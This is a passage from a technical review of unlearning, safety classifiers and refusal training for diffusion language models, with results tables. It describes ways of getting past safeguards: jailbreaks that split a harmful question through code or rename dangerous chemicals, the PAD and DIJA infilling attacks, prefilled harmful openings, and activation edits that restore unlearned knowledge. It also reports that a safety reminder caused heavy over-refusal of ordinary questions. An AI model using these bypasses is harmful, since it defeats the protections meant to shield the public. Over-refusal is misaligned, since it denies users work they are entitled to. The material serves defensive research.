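Here $h$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer, $x_f$ and $x_r$ for texts from the forget and retain sets, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a vector of length $c$ in a random direction $u$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) mentions a variant that replaces the random direction with one associated with refusal, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes another that adapts $c$ to the size of the activations.

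RMU passes the definition and loss questions, but on LLaDA it would probably need the same change as circuit breaking, because LLaDA's activations depend on which tokens are masked. LLaDA makes its predictions at masked positions, so training on complete passages would not act directly on the activations it uses to fill a gap. The obvious adaptation is to mask the forget texts at random ratios and apply the same push to the activations at the masked positions.

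No one appears to have published a test of RMU on a diffusion language model. Lee and colleagues, and Garber and Tirer, compared only methods that work on output probabilities. Testing RMU would be informative even though RMU-style unlearning is a fairly weak safeguard in autoregressive models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack that restored an unlearned model's accuracy on biology questions to its level before unlearning by altering the model's activations, without changing its weights. The survey also describes a side effect in some unlearned models, where words from the forget set act as a trigger and worsen answers to harmless questions that contain them.

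### Masked Diffusion Unlearning

Instead of porting an old loss, one can start from what a masked model does. It can answer a question, and it can also fill in the same answer with the question hidden. Lee and colleagues reason that the difference between the two predictions is what the model has learned about that question, and that unlearning should remove it. Their method, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), handles each forget example as follows:

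1. It draws a mask ratio $t$ and hides each answer token with probability $t$.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the hidden tokens with the whole question masked as well. This prediction is the anchor.
3. MDU raises the anchor's probabilities to the power $\tau$, a temperature between 0 and 1, and rescales them so that they add up to one.
4. The model in training predicts the same hidden tokens with the question visible.
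5. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's prediction and the anchor.

With $m$ for the masked question, $y_t$ for the partly masked answer, $H$ for its hidden positions and $Z_i$ for the rescaling, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_t)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{Z_i}\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid m,y_t)^{\tau}\right)\right].$$

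Where there is a retain set, an ordinary masked loss on it is added.

One of Lee and colleagues' test questions asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei who writes about leadership. The correct answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. When the question was masked and only the words "The author's full name is" were visible, the frozen model filled in "Rizvi Alvi", so the anchor keeps the form of the answer but not the correct name.

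The temperature $\tau$ determines how evenly the target spreads probability across tokens. If the anchor gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the target keeps these probabilities at $\tau=1$ and changes them to 0.75 and 0.25 at $\tau=0.5$. At $\tau=0$, every token in the vocabulary gets the same probability. Because MDU trains toward a target, it has an endpoint, unlike gradient ascent. When Lee and colleagues tracked the predictions during training, MDU settled near its anchor, while gradient ascent and NPO kept drifting away from the original model.

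The method was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom made up the forget set. Because the authors are invented, the models first had to be trained on the data, for 1,000 passes with LLaDA and 300 with Dream. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. Weighted gradient ascent is a variant that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts with high confidence.

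| Method (Lee and colleagues) | LLaDA, forget (lower is better) | LLaDA, retain (higher is better) | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
| NPO | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
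| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

On LLaDA, ported gradient ascent destroyed the knowledge it was meant to remove and the knowledge it was meant to keep about equally. Ported NPO removed more of the first than the second, but LLaDA still kept a good part of what it should have forgotten. MDU at temperature 0 removed nearly all of it and left the retain set almost unaffected. The pattern on Dream is similar, though more of the targeted knowledge remains, and the best temperature is 0.5.

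ROUGE-L cannot distinguish between a refusal, gibberish and a confident mistake, and MDU produces all three. At temperature 0, LLaDA's answers to forget questions were often broken strings of word fragments. At temperature 1, they were fluent and usually false. Asked for the birth date of an author born on June 9, 1951, the model answered October 26, 1951, which still reveals the year. Gibberish may be acceptable when the aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge, but when the aim is to protect a person's data, an invented fact about that person can itself cause harm.

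Lee and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, where the knowledge comes from pretraining and there is no retain set. LLaDA's score on questions about the targets fell from 0.433 to 0.074 with NPO and to 0.006 with MDU at temperature 0. But its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about related people also fell, from 0.551 to 0.252 with NPO and to 0.330 with MDU. MDU was more precise here than NPO, the ported method, but still not very precise.

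### A leaking anchor and a vanishing gradient

Garber and Tirer found two faults in MDU, of which only one has to do with how diffusion models generate text.

That fault lies in the anchor, which MDU computes by masking the whole question but only part of the answer. The frozen model may therefore receive "The author's □ name is □ Yun-Hwa" and predict "Hsiao" from the rest of the name. Training then moves the new model towards the answer that training is meant to remove. A masked model can leak any part of a name from any other part, whereas an autoregressive model can only leak later parts from earlier ones. Garber and Tirer's remedy is to mask the whole answer when computing the anchor, while still giving the model in training the partly masked answer.

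The other fault concerns the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Let $q$ be the model's distribution over tokens, $p$ the anchor's, and $z$ the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into $q$. The two directions have the gradients

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{\partial z_k}=q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\right),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial z_k}=q_k-p_k.$$

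MDU uses $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, a model that has memorised the first, with probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and a uniform anchor. For the first token, $\log(q_1/p_1)$ is $\log 2.994$, or about 1.097. For each of the others the logarithm is about −5.809. The divergence is the average of these weighted by $q$:

$$0.998\times1.097-0.002\times5.809\approx1.083.$$

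The gradient for the memorised token is $0.998\times(1.0966-1.0828)$, or about 0.014. In the other direction it is $0.998-0.333$, or about 0.665, nearly fifty times as large. MDU therefore pushes less against a token the more firmly the model has memorised it.

This holds only when the token's probability is close to 1. For a vocabulary the size of LLaDA's and a uniform anchor, Garber and Tirer calculate that MDU's direction gives the larger gradient until the probability reaches about 0.93. At 0.999, its gradient is 0.019, compared with 0.999 for the reverse direction.

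Most tokens in the experiment were in the range where MDU is weak. Before unlearning, LLaDA assigned a probability above 0.99 to 77.2% of the forget tokens examined. After nine passes with MDU's direction, 18.8% were still above 0.99, and the share had stopped falling. When the direction was reversed and everything else kept the same, 0.9% remained above 0.99. This is probably an extreme case, because LLaDA had been trained on the TOFU data 1,000 times. A model is likely to assign a lower probability to a fact that appeared a few times in its pretraining data.

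The calculation does not involve masks or token order. Gradient ascent has the same weakness, because its push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability (0.002 in the example), whether or not the model is autoregressive. An autoregressive version of MDU would therefore have had the same fault, so the fault is not evidence that unlearning is harder for diffusion models.

Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU) combines the reversed divergence with the fully masked anchor. Garber and Tirer retrained the models and tuned each older method's learning rate and training length before comparing them on TOFU:

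| Method (Garber and Tirer) | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, retain | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 0.622 | 0.039 | 0.797 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
| EMDU, τ = 1 | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

Garber and Tirer got much worse results for MDU than Lee and colleagues reported. Temperature explains part of the difference on LLaDA, since Lee and colleagues' own retain score at $\tau=1$ was only 0.511. The difference on Dream is harder to explain, because Lee and colleagues reported 0.903 at the same temperature and Garber and Tirer got 0.394. Lee and colleagues had not released their trained models or the learning rate and training length of the unlearning stage. Their published code also took its retain examples from a part of TOFU meant for evaluation, which Garber and Tirer corrected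 before running the code.

In the rerun, a well-tuned port of NPO beat MDU on Dream and came fairly close to EMDU. On LLaDA, EMDU beat NPO by a wide margin. The case for objectives designed for diffusion is therefore strong for LLaDA and modest for Dream. NPO, an objective from autoregressive models, might suit Dream better because Dream began as an autoregressive model and LLaDA did not, but two models are too few to tell.

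After EMDU, models usually give an empty answer to the forget questions. LLaDA did so for 71.8% of them and Dream for 99.0%, while both did so for at most 0.5% of other questions. Garber and Tirer regard this as the safest outcome, since an empty answer cannot leak or invent anything and a developer can display "I don't know" in its place. To test whether EMDU only teaches a model to withhold answers, they trained a model directly to give empty answers to the forget questions. When they hid random parts of the correct answers, that version of LLaDA gave the missing tokens an average probability of 0.245, compared with 0.008 after EMDU. EMDU therefore suppresses the facts themselves to a considerable degree, even when part of the answer is provided.

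Neither team reports fine-tuning its unlearned models to see how quickly the knowledge returns. This is the most important test for open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lasted ten times as long under it as safeguards added later.

### Answer length and number of steps

Whoever runs a diffusion model chooses the maximum length of its answer and the number of denoising steps it takes to write it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning* that the apparent success of unlearning depends heavily on such settings, so testing a model at one setting doesn't show a developer how it behaves at others.

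The number of steps matters, according to Luo and colleagues, because a diffusion model picks the tokens within each step independently of each other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a memorised name has two tokens, and that the model gives each the correct value with probability 0.5 while both are hidden. The chance of getting both right in a single step is 0.25. If the model fills in one first, and seeing the correct token raises the probability of the other to 0.9, the chance is 0.45. Luo and colleagues prove that splitting a fixed order of recovery into finer steps never lowers the probability of an exact match, provided that more correct context never makes a correct prediction less likely. They tested LLaDA on 3,000 e-mail addresses, with 10,000 attempts at each. When it wrote the whole address in one step, 9 addresses each had at least an even chance of being produced, compared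 with 179 when it wrote one token per step.

A fast setting with few steps can make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. Garber and Tirer repeated their TOFU test at six combinations of answer length (32 to 128 tokens) and number of steps (32 to 128). On LLaDA, EMDU's forget score stayed between 0.025 and 0.037, while MDU's ranged from 0.113 to 0.171. On Dream, EMDU's score stayed at zero. Rewording the questions had a somewhat larger effect, raising EMDU's score on LLaDA from 0.030 to 0.090. The sensitivity to generation settings that Zhang and colleagues found is real, but it varies with the unlearning method, and a strong enough method can nearly remove it.

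Zhang and colleagues also found that diffusion models tend to reproduce unlearned information when the gap they are filling has informative text on both sides. To counter this, they used adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a separate language model learns to write surrounding text that elicits the unlearned information, while the diffusion model learns through rewards not to supply it. They report that the resulting models also resisted surrounding text that was not in their training and remained useful for other tasks.

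This approach also had to be adapted for diffusion models. Common reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a model using the probability of each token given the earlier ones, but diffusion models don't have these probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* proposes treating the whole answer as a single action and using a bound on its likelihood. Zhang and colleagues also had to add components to identify which parts of a generation earned the reward and to keep training stable.

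### Gaps with text on both sides

Luo and colleagues' finding that diffusion models leak less from prefixes rests partly on a comparison between an autoregressive and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, that they trained on the same data with the same compute. After further training on the Enron e-mails, for 213 of the 3,000 addresses, the autoregressive model had at least a 50% chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model met that threshold for 16, even when generating one token per step. Because the two models match so closely, this is better evidence on the effect of the training objective than a comparison of LLaDA with another 8-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking interferes with learning long unbroken stretches of text, whereas next-token training develops the skill that the test measures.

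Wang and Asokan measured recall 2.5 to 4.5 times as high when the models were given the text on both sides of a gap as when they were given only the prefix. LLaDA's recall of e-mail addresses rose to 40.5%, an increase at the lower end of that range, and Dream's rose from 2.9% to 10.8%. With text on both sides, LLaDA restored 28.9% of telephone numbers and Dream restored 35.8%. Most of the restored strings were memorised rather than guessed, since LLaDA restored only 1.4% of the addresses and 0.3% of the numbers before it was trained on the messages.

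Neither study tested unlearned models, but their results imply that a diffusion model could pass a prefix test even if unlearning had weakened only one of its routes to a fact.

Recall in reverse order is another such route. LLaDA, a masked model, beat GPT-4o at completing poems backwards, which showed that such a model can reach earlier text from later text. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of prompts and responses with private content. Given only the response, it restored the exact prompt in 3.4% of cases. Given only the prompt, it restored the response in 10.3%. An unlearning test for a masked model should therefore include both "Where was Hsiao Yun-Hwa born?" and "Which author was born in Taipei?"

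Ordinary further training is not a substitute for unlearning. After Wang and Asokan trained their e-mail model on general instructions, it recalled fewer addresses, but its recall of telephone numbers hardly changed. They suspect this is because instruction data overlaps with the kind of text where addresses appear but has little in common with strings of digits.

Tests that ask a model to fill gaps in a text can also exaggerate how much of it the model remembers. With a random half of each passage visible, LLaDA restored 56% of the missing tokens but only 0.37% of the passages in full. The visible words give away many of the missing ones, so a raw recovery rate needs a baseline, ideally from a model that never saw the text. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses this standard for models built so that a developer can switch off the contribution of one source. With the Harry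 Potter books switched off, the model matched one retrained without them, both in how readily adversarial prompts drew out the text and in how fast fine-tuning restored it. The fine-tuning comparison would work unchanged for a diffusion model, but the prompt measure is based on the shortest prefix that produces a passage, so it would have to be changed to count context on both sides.

Another common check for traces of a forget set is a membership test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. These tests too depend on the kind of model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed for diffusion models. It improved on the best earlier test by 30% on a standard measure of detection, and by up to eight times when few false alarms were allowed. After unlearning, a diffusion model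 that passes an older membership test might still fail this one.

Because the authors in TOFU are invented, a baseline would take little compute. A developer could fine-tune a fresh copy of LLaDA on only the 180 authors that the unlearned model is not meant to forget, then test both models with the same questions, gaps and number of denoising steps. If the unlearned model restores a fact more often than the fresh copy does, unlearning has not removed that fact.

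## Checking prompts and finished answers

A safety classifier checks the text that goes into or comes out of a model, so it can block a dangerous answer the model would otherwise give. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas filtering and unlearning limit what the model knows. Most such classifiers are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is harmful. The best-documented ones guard Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

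### Training data from a written constitution

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. They started with a constitution, a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and forbids advice on purifying restricted ones. They turned such lists into training data as follows:

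1. A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated steps translate and paraphrase these texts or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers learn not to block it.

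The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier received only the prompt. The output classifier received only the answer and gave a score after every token, so the system could show users the answer as Claude wrote it and stop once the score passed a threshold. For an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the output classifier's loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(a)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid a^{\le k})\big).$$

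BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises a score that is far from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and acts as a regulariser with weight $\lambda$. The sum runs over every prefix $a^{\le k}$ of the answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the first $k$ tokens whether the whole answer will be harmful.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard for all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for real use. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only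 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also measured each classifier's contribution on a sample of the attackers' prompts. With only Claude's safety training, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from the input classifier, which finishes its check before the model generates anything. These contributions might differ if attackers had faced the input classifier alone and designed their prompts to fool it.

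### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

Checking prompts and answers separately misses some attacks. A user can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, which makes the prompt look harmless. The user can also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that both tricks worked against the earlier design, although the tricks tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

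Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the growing answer after each batch of tokens, reading it together with the prompt. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they added a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm because each one leads only to a second check. Together with newer classifier models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

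Activation probes gave the largest further reduction in computation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model has already produced for a token and converts it into a probability of harm. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

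Such a probe is harder to train when it must score unfinished answers, because the label applies to the whole exchange and even the harmless opening of a harmful answer is labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gave the most weight in the loss to the positions where the probe's harm scores were highest. This reduced the penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless.

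In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System (Cunningham and colleagues) | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
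|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, less than half the rate for the oldest system. The counts are too small to rank the three by robustness. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds, and experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. The savings in computation are much clearer than any gain in robustness.

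### Which parts need a settled beginning

An input classifier is order-agnostic because it finishes before generation starts. A classifier that checks a finished answer is order-agnostic too. It may be an autoregressive model that reads from left to right, but it can read an answer that way regardless of the order in which the guarded model wrote it. Training the classifier doesn't change the guarded model's weights. The constitution and the data made from it can be used whether or not the guarded model generates text from left to right.

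Unlike checking a prompt or a finished answer, scoring an answer as it grows requires the early text to be final. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels each token as the model generates it, which suits an autoregressive model. LLaDA, when run without blocks, has no growing prefix to score. DiffusionGemma can revoke accepted tokens, so a guard that checks a canvas before it is finished might flag words that never reach the user.

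The fix is to change when the check runs. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a range of schedules, from a check after every token to a single check of the whole response, with a check after each sentence in between. For DiffusionGemma, the natural schedule is one check per canvas. An exchange classifier already scores tokens in batches, and Anthropic's output classifier was trained on every possible beginning of an answer, which prepares it for a text that breaks off after 256 tokens. LLaDA without blocks would need to finish the whole answer before the check. Users would wait longer for the first words, but they would not see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it. The delay matters less if the model writes quickly.

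Probes, like any detector fitted to one model's activations, need refitting for each new model, whatever its generation order. Many also assume a prefix, meaning the text generated so far. In *AERIC* (2026), the monitor's decision at each step must depend only on what the model has already computed. *PGuard* (2026) assesses the text up to a token in the same pass that predicts the next token. A diffusion model produces new activations for every position at every denoising step, so a developer has to choose which step and positions to read.

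Lee, Han and Kim (2026) showed in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* that such a probe can work. Their detector has only about 4,000 parameters and averages the activations over the first finished block of 32 tokens. Its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful generation above a random harmless one) was 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream. They fitted it to each model separately, using a different layer and threshold for each. Porting a probe therefore seems to require refitting it, but not a new method.

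DiffusionGemma may make this easier still, because a probe could read the activations from its causal encoding of each finished canvas, which have the same left-to-right form as an autoregressive model's. Nobody appears to have tried such a probe. A developer who switched to diffusion without a working probe could use the cascade of external classifiers instead, which needed about eight times as much compute as the system with the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison.

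### Text placed inside the answer

Users of an autoregressive model can supply at most the beginning of an answer, but infilling lets users of a masked diffusion model place text anywhere in it. Suppose a user submits "The nurse □ the □ cabinet" as a partly written answer, and the model adds "locked" and "medicine". A classifier that receives only the newly generated words gets "locked medicine", and one that receives only the user's message, without the partly written answer, gets none of the sentence. A harmful text could be split in the same way, much like the question scattered through computer code.

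A classifier for such a system must therefore receive the whole canvas, with the user's and the model's words in position. It should check the canvas before generation, when the supplied text is in effect part of the prompt, and again afterwards. An exchange classifier could do this if the surrounding software passes it the full text. A hosted service can also avoid the problem by not letting users write in the answer field, but then it could not offer infilling.

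The performance of some classifiers also depends on where the harmful part of a text appears. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, placed a harmful phrase at different points in prompts padded with harmless filler. Several autoregressive guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt. The researchers' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model and stayed close to its best performance wherever the phrase appeared.

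LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text $x$ it has to judge and compares how well it can restore them under two assumptions, with any other text (such as the prompt, when it judges an answer) visible as context $c$:

$$s=\log p_\theta(x\mid c,\text{unsafe})-\log p_\theta(x\mid c,\text{safe}).$$

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the text better. The two terms are estimates, computed from three random masks for each label. Across six public datasets, the diffusion guard's average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 84.9, almost the same as the 84.8 scored by WildGuard, the best autoregressive guard on this measure. Its stated confidence was also more reliable than that of the other strong guards. Diffusion can therefore be useful in the classifier as well as in the guarded model, but the datasets contain standard moderation data and do not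 test how well a guard judges answers written by diffusion models.

### Classifiers trained on autoregressive text

A classifier can have trouble with a finished answer even when the generation order no longer matters. An autoregressive model wrote Anthropic's synthetic training answers, so a classifier trained on them may misjudge the clashing words that parallel generation can produce. Lek and colleagues cite earlier findings that guard models become overconfident or poorly calibrated when the model writing the responses changes. A guard might therefore need new thresholds for LLaDA even if it still ranks harmful answers above harmless ones.

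No one appears to have published a test of a guard model on human-labelled diffusion outputs. The closest evidence comes from Lee, Han and Kim, who graded the same answers with Llama Guard 4, a guard model, and gpt-oss-20b, a general language model given a grading prompt. They attacked Dream with DIJA, which gives a diffusion model an answer with gaps to fill in. Llama Guard 4 classified 64.3% of the answers as unsafe, while gpt-oss-20b classified only 7.3% as successful attacks. On LLaDA the two figures were much closer, at 78.0% and 92.9%.

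This gap means that an attack success rate for Dream can depend heavily on the judge. It does not show that Llama Guard 4 was wrong, because the gpt-oss prompt also asked how convincing and specific an answer was. An answer on a forbidden subject can therefore be unsafe by Llama Guard 4's standard but too vague to be useful by the gpt-oss prompt's. A fair test would give an autoregressive model and a diffusion model the same requests, have people label the answers, and then compare a guard's error rates on the two sets.

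### DiffuGuard and a plain safety reminder

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, tested a defence built for diffusion models alongside one that would work with any model that reads a prompt. DiffuGuard has two parts. The first acts on the choice of which predictions to keep. Always keeping the most confident ones can discard the beginnings of a refusal, so DiffuGuard ranks a prediction with confidence $c_i$ by

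$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ the current step and $N$ the total number of steps. The randomness is strongest at the start, when the first fixed words do most to determine the rest, and falls to zero by the end.

The second part, an audit, compares the model's activations for the full prompt with its activations for the bare request, without the attacker's template. If the two differ too much, DiffuGuard masks 90% of the first block again and has the model rewrite it, barring each old token from its former position. Using this on real traffic would require a way to extract the bare request from what a user types.

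The plain defence, called a self-reminder, is a short instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests politely and suggest safe alternatives. Li and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that another language model finds very improbable. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four diffusion models: LLaDA, its successor LLaDA 1.5, Dream and MMaDA. PAD, like DIJA, is an attack designed for diffusion models. It plants phrases typical of a compliant answer at several points.

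| Defence (Li and colleagues) | Four general jailbreak sets | PAD | DIJA | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 47.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 19.3% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 41.9% |
| Reminder | 11.3% | 55.6% | 97.7% | 33.1% |
| DiffuGuard | 18.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| DiffuGuard and reminder | 8.0% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 14.7% |

DiffuGuard alone lowers the overall average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper also reports that DiffuGuard reduces the success rate of PAD and DIJA from 96.8% to 27.9%, but that result comes from combining it with the reminder. These two attacks still succeed 46.6% of the time with DiffuGuard alone and 76.6% with the reminder alone.

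The reminder outperformed DiffuGuard on general jailbreaks, although nothing in it is specific to diffusion. It was almost useless against DIJA, probably because the attacker has already written much of the answer and left little room for a refusal. The average for PAD covers widely different results, since the reminder reduced the attack's success to 15.0% on LLaDA 1.5 but left it at 98.7% on Dream. An order-agnostic defence can therefore work well on diffusion models against general jailbreaks and still fail against attacks that exploit how these models generate text.

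When attackers who knew about the defences used another language model to probe the audit's threshold, PAD's success rate against the combined defence rose from 24.4% to 65.6% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% on Dream.

Lee, Han and Kim later got much less favourable results for both defences. On one set of requests, DiffuGuard lowered DIJA's success rate against LLaDA only from 85.5% to 76.5%. On the same requests, it raised the average success rate of three attacks against Dream from 18.5% to 42.2%, and about nine in ten of the answers were broken text. It also cut LLaDA's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.5% to 12.7%, whereas Li and colleagues had measured a drop from 74.7% to 71.7%. The reminder stopped nearly all attacks that used persuasion, but it roughly doubled the success rate of a long role-play prompt, from 32.7% to 63.7%. It also made LLaDA refuse 84.6% of the questions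 in a test of excessive refusal, up from 11.5%.

Differences in set-up may explain part of this. DiffuGuard repairs only the first block of an answer. Li and colleagues treated LLaDA's whole 128-token answer as one block, so the repair could rewrite nearly all of it, while Lee, Han and Kim used blocks of 32 tokens. The two teams also used different judges. None of these differences obviously accounts for the collapse in mathematics, and DiffuGuard's benefits remain uncertain until someone reproduces them under matched settings.

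### Harm that appears only in the answer

An input classifier is the easiest of these safeguards to move to a diffusion model, but it cannot detect harm that emerges only in the answer, as when an innocent-looking prompt leads the model to write something dangerous. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* that Llama Guard 2, without seeing the answers, detected 71.6% of the jailbreak prompts that one automated method had produced for a large Llama model.

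Their remedy is to have very small language models draft answers to the prompt, then show a guard both the prompt and the drafts. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from the large model often gets one from a small model too. Adding the drafts reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with checking the prompt alone, though the benefit varied widely. The small models were autoregressive, so a developer who wanted to screen infilling requests this way would probably need a small diffusion model instead.

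## Refusals in the first words and defences against prefilled answers

Refusal training changes the model itself, so the model declines harmful requests even when no classifier checks the prompt or the answer. In autoregressive models, this training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so it depends closely on left-to-right order.

### How the first words carry a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training, token by token. They took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer $h$ to each. For every position $k$ in an answer to an instruction $x$, they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the safety-trained ("aligned") model and those of its base model:

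$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h^{<k})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h^{<k})\big).$$

In the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues examined, the divergence between the aligned and base models was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next word much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

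The aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Such an opening reduces harmful answers even from a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, compliance rarely follows a refusal, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. An autoregressive model always generates the opening first and conditions every later token on it, so safety training can succeed by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens.

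By the chain rule, the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and does not change the second. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, but the model is just as likely as before to complete it once someone supplies the first token.

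Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse in its first words. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model generates itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

A prefill is text placed in the model's answer before the model begins to write, so it can replace the opening refusal. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

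### Recovery examples and protected early tokens

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to train on answers that start badly and then recover. Each example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model learns to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

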